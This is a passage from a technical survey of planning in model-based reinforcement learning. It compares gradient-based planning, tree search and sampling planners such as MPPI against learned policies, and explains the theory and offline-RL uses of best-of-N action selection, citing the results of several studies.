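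Because the score is a distance rather than a learned return, overestimated values can't affect the planner's choice, though a misleading distance still can. For example, a cube just behind a barrier may look almost the same as a cube at its target position, yet moving it there may require a long detour. The score also doesn't account for what happens after the planning horizon, so the planner may need either a goal it can reach within the horizon or a distance that shrinks steadily along the route.

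### Backpropagating through the model

Sampling treats the world model as a black box that turns plans into scores. But the model is a chain of differentiable networks, so a program can also compute how a small change to each action would change the score. Planning by backpropagation starts with a guess, simulates it once, computes the gradient of the score with respect to all H actions, and moves them together:

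$$a_t \leftarrow a_t + \alpha\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_t}$$

where α is the step size. Repeating this improves the plan as long as the model is right about the slope. With H = 0 there is no simulation, the score is just Q(z₀,a₀), and the method reduces to gradient refinement of a single action. With H = 3, the first action also affects the terminal value through every state in between:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_0}\left[\gamma^3 Q\right] = \gamma^3\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z_3}\,\frac{\partial z_3}{\partial z_2}\,\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial a_0}$$

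Gradient-based planning is attractive because it is efficient, especially when actions have many dimensions. The space that CEM searches grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas the gradient gains only one component for each. The idea goes back to 1960, when researchers applied it to known equations of motion. With learned models, however, it long produced worse plans than sampling. Spieler and Behnke cite three studies between 2020 and 2025 with that result, and note that earlier researchers blamed the gradients without analysing them in detail. Dream-MPC outperforms sampling on many tasks by using gradients to refine a few plans proposed by the policy, with 15 model evaluations per action.

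Part of the problem is that the formula multiplies the slopes of several learned networks, and a long product of slopes can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. Ordinary training also doesn't check the slopes. It teaches a dynamics model to predict the next state accurately, and a model can do that well on average while its predictions fluctuate between similar actions. Gradient ascent can get stuck on such a fluctuation or follow it to a plan that scores well only in the model.

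### The train-test gap

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They used DINO-WM, which scores a plan by its distance to the goal, so lower is better. For each plan, they took the distance achieved in the real simulator and subtracted the distance the world model predicted. In a maze task, gradient planning steadily reduced the predicted distance without improving the true distance. With CEM, there was almost no gap between the two. One plausible reason is that CEM moves towards regions where many samples score well, so it is less likely to end up on a narrow spot where the model is wrong.

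The "train-test gap" is the mismatch between training the model to predict what follows an expert's action and using it to guide a search through actions that no expert would take. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that planning may fail because the search reaches states that training never covered, or because the score changes too erratically with the actions for gradient descent to work. They tested a remedy for each problem.

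Online World Modeling broadens the coverage of the world model's training data. It plans by gradient descent, executes the planned actions in the simulator, and adds the resulting trajectories to the data. The model then learns the true outcomes of plans it had predicted wrongly. The drawback is that the method needs a simulator during training.

Adversarial World Modeling addresses the jaggedness and works from the existing dataset alone. For each recorded step, it finds a small change to the compressed state and the action that makes the model's prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model to predict the original next state anyway:

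$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\ |\delta_a|\le\epsilon_a} \|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a) - z'\|^2\right]$$

Here f_θ is the dynamics model, z′ is the recorded next state, and the limits ε scale with the spread of the training data. Finding the exact worst case would be slow, so the method takes one gradient step in the direction that increases the prediction error and clips the result to stay within ε. A stronger attack with several steps brought similar gains but took more computation. This training makes the model's predictions less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. It also makes them slightly inaccurate, since a slightly different push really does move the cube differently. That may be why planning got worse when the permitted changes were too large.

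The tests covered two navigation tasks (PointMaze and Wall), pushing a block into position (PushT), a reaching task (Reacher), and manipulating rope and granular material. The table gives success rates in percent for the first four tasks. Agrawal and colleagues ran the online variant only where a fast simulator was available.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online variant | Gradient, adversarial variant | CEM |
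|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

On rope, the adversarial variant and CEM both scored 39 on a measure of how closely the final shape matched the goal. On granular material, they scored 79 and 80, respectively. Gradient planning with an adversarially trained model matched or beat CEM on five of the six tasks and came within a point on the other, in about a tenth of the time.

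The revised paper concludes that wider data coverage isn't enough and that a smooth score matters more. The results on PushT and Wall support this, since the online variant gained nothing there. But on PointMaze, the online variant raised success by 20 points without reducing the measured gap between model and simulator, so the gap can't fully explain why plans fail.

A further test used recorded human motion instead of a simulator, and no robot carried out the plans. The planner had to find a sequence of body movements, with 48 numbers per action, that led to a target pose. At the longest horizon, CEM did worse than gradient planning even with the original model, as one would expect if sampling works worst in high dimensions.

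On one A100 graphics processor, optimising a single PushT plan took from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradients, and from a few minutes to more than half an hour with CEM. DINO-WM is a large image-based model, and even with a tenfold speed-up it plans far more slowly than the early MPPI controllers, which produced 40 or 50 plans a second. Agrawal and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the method could run reliably on real hardware at a reasonable rate.

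### Tree search for discrete actions

Averaging plans makes sense when an action is a force or an angle, but not when it is a chess move, because there is no move halfway between castling and taking a pawn. For discrete actions, MuZero and similar systems use Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on the same learned parts. The current state is the root of the tree, and each branch is an action. In each simulation, the program follows branches from the root, favouring actions that have scored well so far, that it has rarely tried, or to which the policy gives a high probability. When it reaches an action it hasn't explored, the world model predicts the reward and the next state, and the value network estimates the return from there. The program then updates the average scores of the actions along the path, so later simulations concentrate on promising lines. These lines grow deeper than poor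 ones, whereas every plan in TD-MPC2 has the same length. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays a move that the search visited often, observes the reply and searches again. Hansen and colleagues left extending TD-MPC2 to discrete actions as an open problem, and suggest tree search as a way to do it. Other researchers have applied tree search to continuous control by sampling a limited set of actions at each state.

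## How much does planning add to the policy alone?

TD-MPC2's planner also collects the training data, so a high score for the whole agent can come from better data, better choices at run time, or both. To measure only the run-time effect, researchers freeze a trained agent's networks and score the agent with the planner on and then off. With the planner off, the agent executes the policy's own actions.

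How much planning adds still depends on how well the policy learned. In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021), Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues trained policies for simulated walking robots on experience that a planner had helped to collect. On the hardest tasks, these agents clearly beat agents trained without planning when the planner was on, but did only about as well when it was off. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the policy learned poorly because the planner's actions were so different from its own. A large gain from planning can therefore mean that the policy is worse than it needed to be.

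### MuZero with and without search

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of tree search in MuZero: supplying the targets that the policy learns to match, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at evaluation. They trained versions of MuZero with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy Pacman with generated mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three DeepMind Control tasks with discretized actions. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

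| Search supplies policy targets | Search acts in training | Search acts at evaluation | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (one-step lookahead only) | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No (one-step lookahead only) | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search during training raised the median by 43.6 points, and search at evaluation added the last 9.7. In a separate test of fully trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go, turning on search at evaluation added 7.4 points. Search at evaluation helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright.

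More search didn't help much either. MuZero normally ran between 10 and 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the normal budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate over long simulations. But when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, extra search raised the median by only about two points. The main exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. That gain may be inflated, since the simulator contains information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

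Another test points to the value estimates. It replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action, including those to which the policy gives low probability. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. Sokoban has five actions per state, so with five simulations the search evaluates each action once and takes the one with the highest value. This did far worse than following the policy, probably because the value network had little training on the results of moves the policy rarely chooses, so its largest errors were there.

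### TD-MPC2's planner against its own policy

Planning at run time adds much more in some continuous control tasks. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) ran frozen TD-MPC2 agents with and without the planner on 103 tasks. The tasks came from DeepMind Control, from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, where robot arms handle objects, and from MyoSuite, where the policy controls simulated muscles. They repeated the comparison on 102 of the tasks with disturbances: noise in the observations and motor commands, altered gravity, a sudden kick, and intermittent pushes.

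| Suite | Planner | Policy alone | Planner, disturbed | Policy alone, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return, maximum 1,000) | 820 | 560 | 616 | 390 |
| Meta-World (% success) | 84 | 82 | 51 | 49 |
| MyoSuite (% success) | 40 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| ManiSkill2 (% success) | 65 | 48 | 66 | 63 |

In undisturbed conditions, the planner raised the average return on DeepMind Control by 46% and more than doubled the success rate on MyoSuite, but made almost no difference on Meta-World. The ManiSkill2 figures are very uncertain, with confidence intervals of more than 50 points. On DeepMind Control, each step took 27.3 milliseconds with the planner and 1.9 without it.

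The averages hide large differences between tasks. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the planner and the policy throughout TD-MPC2's training. The two performed similarly on Walker Run, but on Humanoid Run and Dog Run the policy improved little while the planner reached high scores. Spieler and Behnke measured the same kind of gap in fully trained agents. On Dog Walk the planner scored 933 and the policy 298, and on Humanoid Walk they scored 899 and 142. On Acrobot, whose action is a single number, they scored 595 and 551.

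Wang and colleagues also measured how far the search moved from the policy's proposals. At each step, they took the predicted score of the plan the planner selected and subtracted the average predicted score of the policy's proposed plans. On the humanoid and dog tasks, this difference kept growing during training. It relies on the agent's own predictions, so by itself it could reflect overestimation, but the actual returns show the same pattern.

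They argue that such a gap also makes the planner worse, because its terminal value estimates the return from following the policy after the last simulated step. Suppose a three-step plan leaves the dog in mid-stride at full speed, and the dog would keep running if the planner chose the next actions but fall if the policy did. A critic that is accurate for the policy gives that state a low value, so the planner may reject a good plan.

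### Training the policy to imitate the planner

Wang and colleagues' remedy, bootstrapped model predictive control (BMPC), keeps TD-MPC2's world model and MPPI search but changes how the policy learns. BMPC trains the policy to match the search's final distribution over actions. A value network then learns the return from following this improved policy. Better values and proposals improve the planner, which gives the policy better actions to imitate. AlphaZero and MuZero learn from their tree searches in the same way.

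Stored plans go out of date as the networks improve, but planning again for every training example would be far too slow. BMPC therefore replans only 20 stored examples after every ten updates and reuses the stored plans for the rest. It replans 0.8% of the examples used in training, compared with 99% or more in earlier methods of this kind, which adds 10–20% to the training time.

With this change, the gap nearly disappeared on DeepMind Control, including the dog and humanoid tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy can replace the planner at run time when a task needs fast responses. The agent as a whole also learned faster than TD-MPC2, taking an average of 90,000 steps to reach a return of 795 on the seven hardest locomotion tasks, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

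An ablation on Dog Run and Humanoid Run shows that the imitating policy helped mainly by giving the planner a better terminal value. When the imitating policy only proposed plans and the original policy still determined the value estimates, the planner did no better than before. It improved once the value estimates were also based on the imitating policy.

Imitation is less reliable when it starts after training has finished. Goh and colleagues trained a small network to copy the actions of frozen TD-MPC2 planners. On DeepMind Control, its average return was 623, compared with 560 for the original policy and 820 for the planner. On MyoSuite it recovered most of the gap, with 35% success, but on ManiSkill2 its success rate was 19%, well below the original policy's. The copied actions came from episodes in which the planner was in control, so the network had little guidance for recovering from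 its own mistakes. BMPC uses examples from the whole of training, and its values adapt to the policy as it learns.

### Refining a few plans with gradients

Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC starts from the policy and searches only nearby. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It runs the policy inside the world model five times, adding some randomness, to get five plans of three actions each.
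2. It blends each action with the corresponding action from the previous time step's plan, giving 90% of the weight to the new action and 10% to the old one.
3. It simulates each plan and adds up the predicted rewards and the terminal value, with a small penalty where the value estimates disagree.
4. It computes the gradient of each plan's score and moves all the plan's actions one small step uphill.
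5. It executes the first action of the plan with the highest score.

Blending in the old plan keeps some of the earlier optimisation, so one gradient step per time step can be enough. The procedure takes 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 evaluations of the world model, compared with 9,216 for MPPI.

That is about 600 times fewer, yet it saves almost no time on a fast graphics processor. On Acrobot, choosing an action took 18.2 milliseconds with Dream-MPC and 18.8 with BMPC's MPPI planner. MPPI evaluates its plans in parallel, so extra plans add little time, and Dream-MPC needs an additional backward pass through the model. Similarly, when Goh and colleagues cut MPPI's samples from 512 to 64 on DeepMind Control, the time per step fell only from 27.3 to 26.9 milliseconds, while the return dropped from 820 to 639. Fewer evaluations might matter more on a robot's small onboard computer, but Spieler and Behnke timed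 their method only on a desktop graphics card.

In the tests, Dream-MPC replaced the MPPI planner in trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents. They covered 24 tasks, eight each from DeepMind Control, Meta-World and HumanoidBench, with three trained agents per task and ten test episodes per agent. The table gives the average for each suite.

| Networks | Action chosen by | DeepMind Control (return) | Meta-World (% success) | HumanoidBench (return) |
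|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Policy alone | 367 | 38 | 224 |
| TD-MPC2 | MPPI | 657 | 67 | 761 |
| TD-MPC2 | Dream-MPC | 433 | 62 | 379 |
| BMPC | Policy alone | 706 | 83 | 428 |
| BMPC | MPPI | 711 | 58 | 769 |
| BMPC | Dream-MPC | 725 | 79 | 874 |

With BMPC's networks, Dream-MPC's mean score was 20.5% higher than MPPI's, after scores were rescaled to be comparable across tasks. With TD-MPC2's networks, Dream-MPC improved on the policy alone by 43.4% but usually scored below MPPI. On Dog Walk, for example, it raised the policy's score from 298 to 389, while MPPI reached 933. Dream-MPC adjusts five plans close to the policy's proposals by one small step each, so if the policy is bad, most of the plans remain bad. MPPI searches more broadly and can move further from those proposals.

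One task, Reach, heavily affects the HumanoidBench averages because its returns are in the thousands, while the others are mostly in the tens or hundreds. Without Reach, Dream-MPC raises the average of TD-MPC2's policy only from 34 to 40, compared with 150 for MPPI. Dream-MPC's gain is larger with BMPC, whose policy averages 187 on the same seven tasks, compared with 289 for MPPI and 377 for Dream-MPC.

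On Meta-World, BMPC's policy did best with no planner. This may be partly chance, because nearly all of these agents either succeeded in every test episode or failed in every one, so a single agent can change a task's success rate by 33 points. The choice of tasks also matters, since TD-MPC2's planner gained 29 points over its policy on these eight tasks but only two points on the larger set of Meta-World tasks that Goh and colleagues used.

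Spieler and Behnke removed parts of Dream-MPC one at a time to see what each contributed, using BMPC's networks on four tasks. In the version without a policy, they replaced the five proposals with 512 random plans and allowed five gradient steps.

| Version | Acrobot | Humanoid Run | Reach | Button Press (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, no planning | 564 | 458 | 2,117 | 100 |
| Five plans, no gradient step | 579 | 496 | 2,362 | 97 |
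| Full Dream-MPC | 596 | 531 | 4,348 | 67 |
| Random plans instead of the policy's | 554 | 7 | 842 | 70 |

On Humanoid Run, about half the gain came from choosing among unrefined plans and half from the gradient step. On Reach, nearly all the gain came from the gradient step. On Button Press, where the policy already succeeded every time, the gradient step made performance worse. Random plans were almost good enough for Acrobot but useless for Humanoid Run, where each action has 24 numbers, even though using them took roughly five to ten times as long.

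Further optimisation doesn't reliably help. In some tasks, more gradient steps or a longer planning horizon lowered the score, perhaps because the model is inaccurate beyond the horizon used in training. Dream-MPC also worked from camera images, averaging 521 on six DeepMind Control tasks, compared with 504 for MPPI and 487 for BMPC's policy.

Staying close to the policy is a disadvantage during training. When Dream-MPC also chose the training actions, it matched MPPI on simpler tasks but ended up somewhat worse on high-dimensional ones. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to a lack of exploration, since MPPI's random samples sometimes lead the agent to good actions that the policy would never propose.

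### Weak policies, large action spaces and unfamiliar tasks

Planning can improve a weak policy the most, but the planner still needs reasonable proposals. Byravan and colleagues tested this with fixed components and no terminal value. Their proposal policy had learned typical movements of the robot's body but received no information about the goal. For a four-legged ant walking forward, this policy scored 615 alone and 1,222 with a planner and a learned model, compared with about 1,580 for a near-optimal agent. In a harder task, where a small humanoid robot with 20 joints had to move into a series of target poses, planning raised the score from 36 to 170, still far below the near-optimal 730. With random proposals, the score was only about 11, even when the planner had the exact simulator, 2,000 samples and a 30-step horizon.

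Large action spaces matter mainly because they make it hard to train a good policy. On Dog Walk, where an action has 38 numbers, TD-MPC2's planner more than tripled its policy's score. BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner, and on the same task its policy scored 930 and its planner 937. Such training doesn't always make planning redundant, though. On HumanoidBench, where an action has 61 numbers, both planners scored much higher than BMPC's policy.

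The evidence is mixed on whether planning helps more in unfamiliar conditions, where it could work out a response that the policy never learned. Under the disturbances that Goh and colleagues tested on DeepMind Control, the planner's return fell by 25% and the policy's by 30%. The planner's relative advantage therefore grew from 46% to 58%, but its absolute advantage shrank from 260 points to 226. A disturbance can also take the world model and the critic outside their training data. An inexact model can still be useful if it ranks the options correctly. Alver and Precup formalize this for a choice between two policies, where the model only has to rank them in the same order as the real environment.

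Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the test mazes. They conclude that planning can't make up for a policy and value function that generalise poorly.

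Planning helps in only some states, so an agent can save time by planning selectively. Goh and colleagues' Fast-TD-MPC measures how far the current compressed state is from familiar ones. It runs the small imitation network in familiar states and the full planner elsewhere. At one setting, it kept 96% of the planner's return on DeepMind Control while cutting the time per step from 27.3 to 6.5 milliseconds. A fixed schedule sometimes works just as well. On MyoSuite, planning at every tenth step and using the imitation network in between matched the full planner's 40% success rate.

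*When to Plan* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that decides at each step whether to plan. Its choices depend on how much delay planning causes, how random the environment is and how competent the fast policy is. When the fast policy kept learning from the planner's actions, the second policy called the planner less and less often.

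## What does choosing the best of several sampled actions achieve?

At each decision, best-of-N draws N actions independently from the reference policy, scores each with the critic and executes the highest-scoring one. Language models use the same procedure, with a prompt in place of the state and a learned reward model in place of the critic. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this version, and much of the theory below comes from work on language models.

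### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

Researchers often call best-of-N "rejection sampling", but in statistics that name belongs to a different procedure, which draws samples from a chosen target distribution. A common target in offline reinforcement learning is the reference policy μ, reweighted by value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp(\alpha\,Q(s,a))$$

With α = 0 this is the reference policy, and as α grows it concentrates on the best actions the reference policy can produce. The formula has the same form as the one MPPI is based on, with 1/α as the temperature.

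Strict rejection sampling draws an action from μ and accepts it with probability exp(α(Q(s,a) − Q_max)), where Q_max is an upper limit on the scores in that state. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting a given action is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a)), so the accepted actions follow the target exactly. If half the draws score 1 and half score 0, with α = 2 and Q_max = 1, the method accepts every good action it draws and 13.5% of the bad ones. It ends up with a good action 88% of the time, after 1.76 draws on average.

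The number of draws varies, though, and can be large. If only 1% of draws have a value of 1 and α = 10, the program needs about 100 draws on average, which is awkward for a robot that has to act on a fixed schedule. The program also has to know Q_max.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) draw a fixed number of candidate actions and pick one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)). This only approximates sampling from the target distribution, but the approximation improves with more candidates. Best-of-N is the extreme case in which α is infinite, so it always picks the candidate with the highest Q-value.

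With α fixed, more candidates bring the weighted choice closer to the same target, while best-of-N becomes greedier with every extra sample. Huang and colleagues built a method for language models that uses a form of rejection sampling. Its guarantees, unlike those of best-of-N, don't weaken as N grows.

### What N buys with a perfect ranker

If the critic ranks every action correctly, best-of-N selection picks an action from the top 5% of the policy's actions whenever at least one of the N samples falls there. Each sample misses the top 5% with probability 0.95, so the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − 0.95^N. This is 56% for 16 samples, and it takes 59 samples to reach 95%.

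The average gain in value depends on how the values are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N lies on average m_N σ above the mean, where

$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The integrand is x times the density of the largest of N draws.

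| N | Chance of a top-5% action | Chance of beating one fresh sample | Average gain, in standard deviations | Divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 81% | 97% | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The third column is N/(N+1), the probability that the best of N sampled actions beats a fresh sample when no two actions tie. Each of the N + 1 independent samples is then equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one beats the other N with probability 1/(N+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that N/(N+1) is an upper limit on this win rate in general.

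The benefit of sampling more actions diminishes quickly. Suppose the pushes a policy proposes succeed with an average probability of 0.40 and a standard deviation σ of 0.10. The best of four succeeds about 50% of the time, the best of 16 about 58% and the best of 32 about 61%. σ matters as much as N, because a policy that proposes nearly the same push every time gains almost nothing from further samples.

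Small gains per decision can add up over a long task. If success requires an action from the better half of the policy's range at each of ten decisions, the policy alone succeeds 0.1% of the time. Choosing the best of four samples raises this to 52%, because a decision fails only if all four samples come from the worse half. This may partly explain why extra samples helped Lin and colleagues' imitation policy so much on Puzzle-4x4.

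### A safeguard and a ceiling

The last column of the table measures how far best-of-N departs from the reference policy. Let u be the fraction of the policy's actions that score below a given action. Best-of-N selects that action only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely as under the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected actions. For the best of N samples, log u averages −1/N, so

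$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \mu) = \log N + (N-1)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers on language models treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because the same output can be sampled more than once. If a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. For continuous actions, where exact repeats are unlikely, the formula is exact as long as no two actions have the same score.

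The divergence grows only logarithmically with N, so N can be used to control how far the policy may stray from the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) uses N this way because a divergence penalty is difficult to compute directly for a flow policy.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence from the reference policy to best-of-N by N − 1 − log N. At N = 16 this bound is 12.2, compared with 1.84 for the divergence from best-of-N to the reference policy. Best-of-N only picks actions that the reference policy can sample, but it almost never picks ones the critic scores poorly, even if they are common under the reference policy.

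Best-of-N makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under the policy, even if the critic is badly wrong, because the ratio N·u^(N−1) can't exceed N. Suppose the policy shoves the cube off the table once in 10,000 draws and a faulty critic always ranks that shove first. An optimiser that searches every possible action would choose the shove every time, while best-of-16 would choose it about 16 times in 10,000. This protection weakens over long episodes. Over 500 decisions, the chance of at least one shove is 5% with one sample per decision and 55% with 16.

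The same property limits what best-of-N can achieve. If the policy never pushes firmly, no value of N will produce a firm push, and if it pushes firmly once in 1,000 draws, a sample of 16 will usually not include a firm push. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) prove in *EMaQ* that, for problems small enough to list every state and action, as N grows, the value of best-of-N approaches that of the best policy restricted to actions the reference policy can take.

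### Why high-dimensional actions are harder

Suppose an action consists of 25 numbers, each with an independent 50% chance of being good when sampled. The probability that all 25 are good is 0.5²⁵, or about three in 100 million, so it takes about 23 million draws to have a 50% chance of getting at least one such action. A robot arm with five motor commands per step has actions of this size when the policy outputs a chunk of five steps at once.

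Even when partly good actions earn partial value, the gain from best-of-N per coordinate shrinks with the square root of the number of action coordinates. Suppose an action's value is the sum of 25 independent, normally distributed contributions, one per coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 8.8, or 0.35 per coordinate. Picking the best of 16 separately for each coordinate would gain 44. Best-of-N gains less because it has to accept or reject each action as a whole, and an action that is good in one coordinate is often bad in another.

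Real policies do better than this calculation suggests because the coordinates of their actions aren't independent. A policy trained on demonstrations proposes whole movements, such as a push from the left or from the right, and the critic may only need to choose between a few of them. The performance of best-of-N therefore depends heavily on how well the policy has learned which commands belong together.

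### From BCQ to IDQL

The method entered deep offline reinforcement learning as a way to avoid actions whose values the critic couldn't estimate reliably. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data. One agent collected the data, and the other, which only learned from it, performed much worse. Fujimoto et al. attributed the gap to extrapolation error, the error in a critic's estimates for actions that the data doesn't contain.

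Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative network to imitate the recorded actions. The program samples n actions from this network, uses a second network to adjust each one within a small range ±Φ, and chooses the one with the highest value according to the critic. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is plain imitation. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which takes the maximum over all actions. BCQ was the only method they tested that matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task, but plain imitation did best when the data came from an expert.

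The adjustment network reduces the number of samples needed, but it can move actions outside the data. A version of BCQ for discrete actions has no such network and excludes every action whose estimated probability is below a set fraction of the most likely action's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this rule prevents BCQ from discovering an optimal action missing from the data, however large the dataset.

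Ghasemipour and colleagues' expected-max Q-learning (EMaQ) removes the adjustment network for continuous actions as well. It also uses best-of-N when training the critic, whose target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{i \le N} Q(s', a'_i), \qquad a'_1, \ldots, a'_N \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s')$$

With exact values, the critic then estimates the return of the best-of-N policy. This removes the mismatch that arises when a critic trained to estimate Q* ranks a few samples. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, with exact values, a larger N never gives a worse policy. They also prove that the policy's loss relative to the best policy within the data is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest expected shortfall in any state. The shortfall is the difference in value between the best available action and the best of N samples. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so the guarantee is weak unless the samples nearly always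 include a very good action.

In experiments on D4RL, a small N was often enough to improve results substantially. Choosing the best of five uniformly random actions at each step raised a running robot's return from about 0, under a random policy, to about 2,000. On one kitchen dataset, N = 8 raised the score from 46 for imitation to 75. The simplest ant maze needed N = 100 to go from 59 to 91, and in the medium and large mazes no value of N gave a score above 0. On datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, scores tended to fall at large N, and Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that errors in the critic are the cause.

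Results depend heavily on the generative network. EMaQ generates an action one number at a time, each conditional on the ones before. When Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced this network with the kind used in BCQ, results became much worse and no longer improved steadily with N. Yet the two networks scored almost the same without a critic, which suggests their average samples were about equally good. The difference must therefore lie in the unusual samples, which taking the maximum tends to select.

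Chen and colleagues' method, selecting from behaviour candidates (SfBC), uses a diffusion policy. Like a flow policy, a diffusion policy can represent several distinct ways of acting, but it learns to remove noise from an action step by step.

*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) combines a diffusion policy with a critic trained by implicit Q-learning. The two networks are trained separately and used together only at run time, which makes IDQL the clearest early example of best-of-N as an inference-time method. Separate training is also faster, taking about 60 minutes compared with 785 for SfBC.

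They also show that, for τ = 0.9, the IQL critic evaluates the policy that generated the data, except that actions better than V(s) are nine times as likely relative to the others. The program can imitate this policy by sampling candidate actions and choosing among them with the same 9-to-1 weights. Taking the top-scoring candidate worked better in the tests, probably because the weighted choice still sometimes picks a poor action.

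The table gives total scores on D4RL, where 100 on a task is roughly expert performance. Diffusion Q-learning, a rival method, trains a diffusion policy with the critic's gradient.

| Method | How it obtains an action | Nine locomotion tasks | Six ant mazes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Policy trained by weighted imitation | 692.4 | 378.0 | 1,070.4 |
| SfBC | Weighted choice among diffusion samples | 680.4 | 445.2 | 1,125.6 |
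| Diffusion Q-learning | Diffusion policy trained with the critic's gradient | 791.2 | 418.5 | 1,209.7 |
| IDQL | Highest-scoring diffusion sample | 739.2 | 474.6 | 1,213.8 |

Two-thirds of IDQL's gain over IQL comes from the mazes. The comparison doesn't isolate best-of-N, because IDQL also has a more expressive policy. IDQL's advantage over diffusion Q-learning is negligible when each method can use different settings for every task. But when Hansen-Estruch and colleagues allowed only one setting to vary between the two groups of tasks, IDQL scored 1,150.9, IQL 997.9 and diffusion Q-learning 957.4.

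Whether sampling more actions helped IDQL depended on the design of the diffusion network. With a plain network, increasing the number of samples, N, made results worse, especially in the mazes. On toy problems, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had seen similar networks produce some samples far from the data, which a critic may overrate. With a larger, better-regularised network, increasing N improved the locomotion scores and made little difference in the mazes.

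### Choosing among action chunks

In 2025, Li and colleagues' Q-chunking (QC) applied best-of-N to chunks of five consecutive actions. A flow policy proposes N chunks, a critic scores each one as a whole, and the program executes the best chunk in full before sampling again. The critic's training target is the sum of the five recorded rewards and the value of the best of N chunks sampled from the state that follows, so value passes back five steps at a time. Ordinary multi-step targets do this too, but they credit the first action with rewards that also depended on the next four. The chunk critic avoids this problem because it takes all five actions as input.

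Li and colleagues compared this with two versions that select single actions. All three choose among samples from a flow policy. The table shows success rates in percent on OGBench tasks, first after training on a fixed dataset and then after another million steps of interaction.

| Critic and actions | Two cubes | Three cubes | Four cubes | All 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL critic, single actions | 11 → 59 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 36 → 47 |
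| Best-of-N targets, single actions | 68 → 79 | 4 → 23 | 1 → 12 | 51 → 63 |
| Best-of-N targets, chunks (QC) | 67 → 98 | 6 → 64 | 4 → 73 | 52 → 86 |

Before any interaction, chunks made almost no difference (51% against 52%), while training the critic with best-of-N targets did much better than IQL. Chunks helped during interaction, when the arm paused less and reached more varied positions, and so collected more useful experience. Most of QC's final advantage therefore comes from better training rather than better selection at run time. A variant that avoids selecting among samples by training a one-step policy against the chunk critic also reached 86%.

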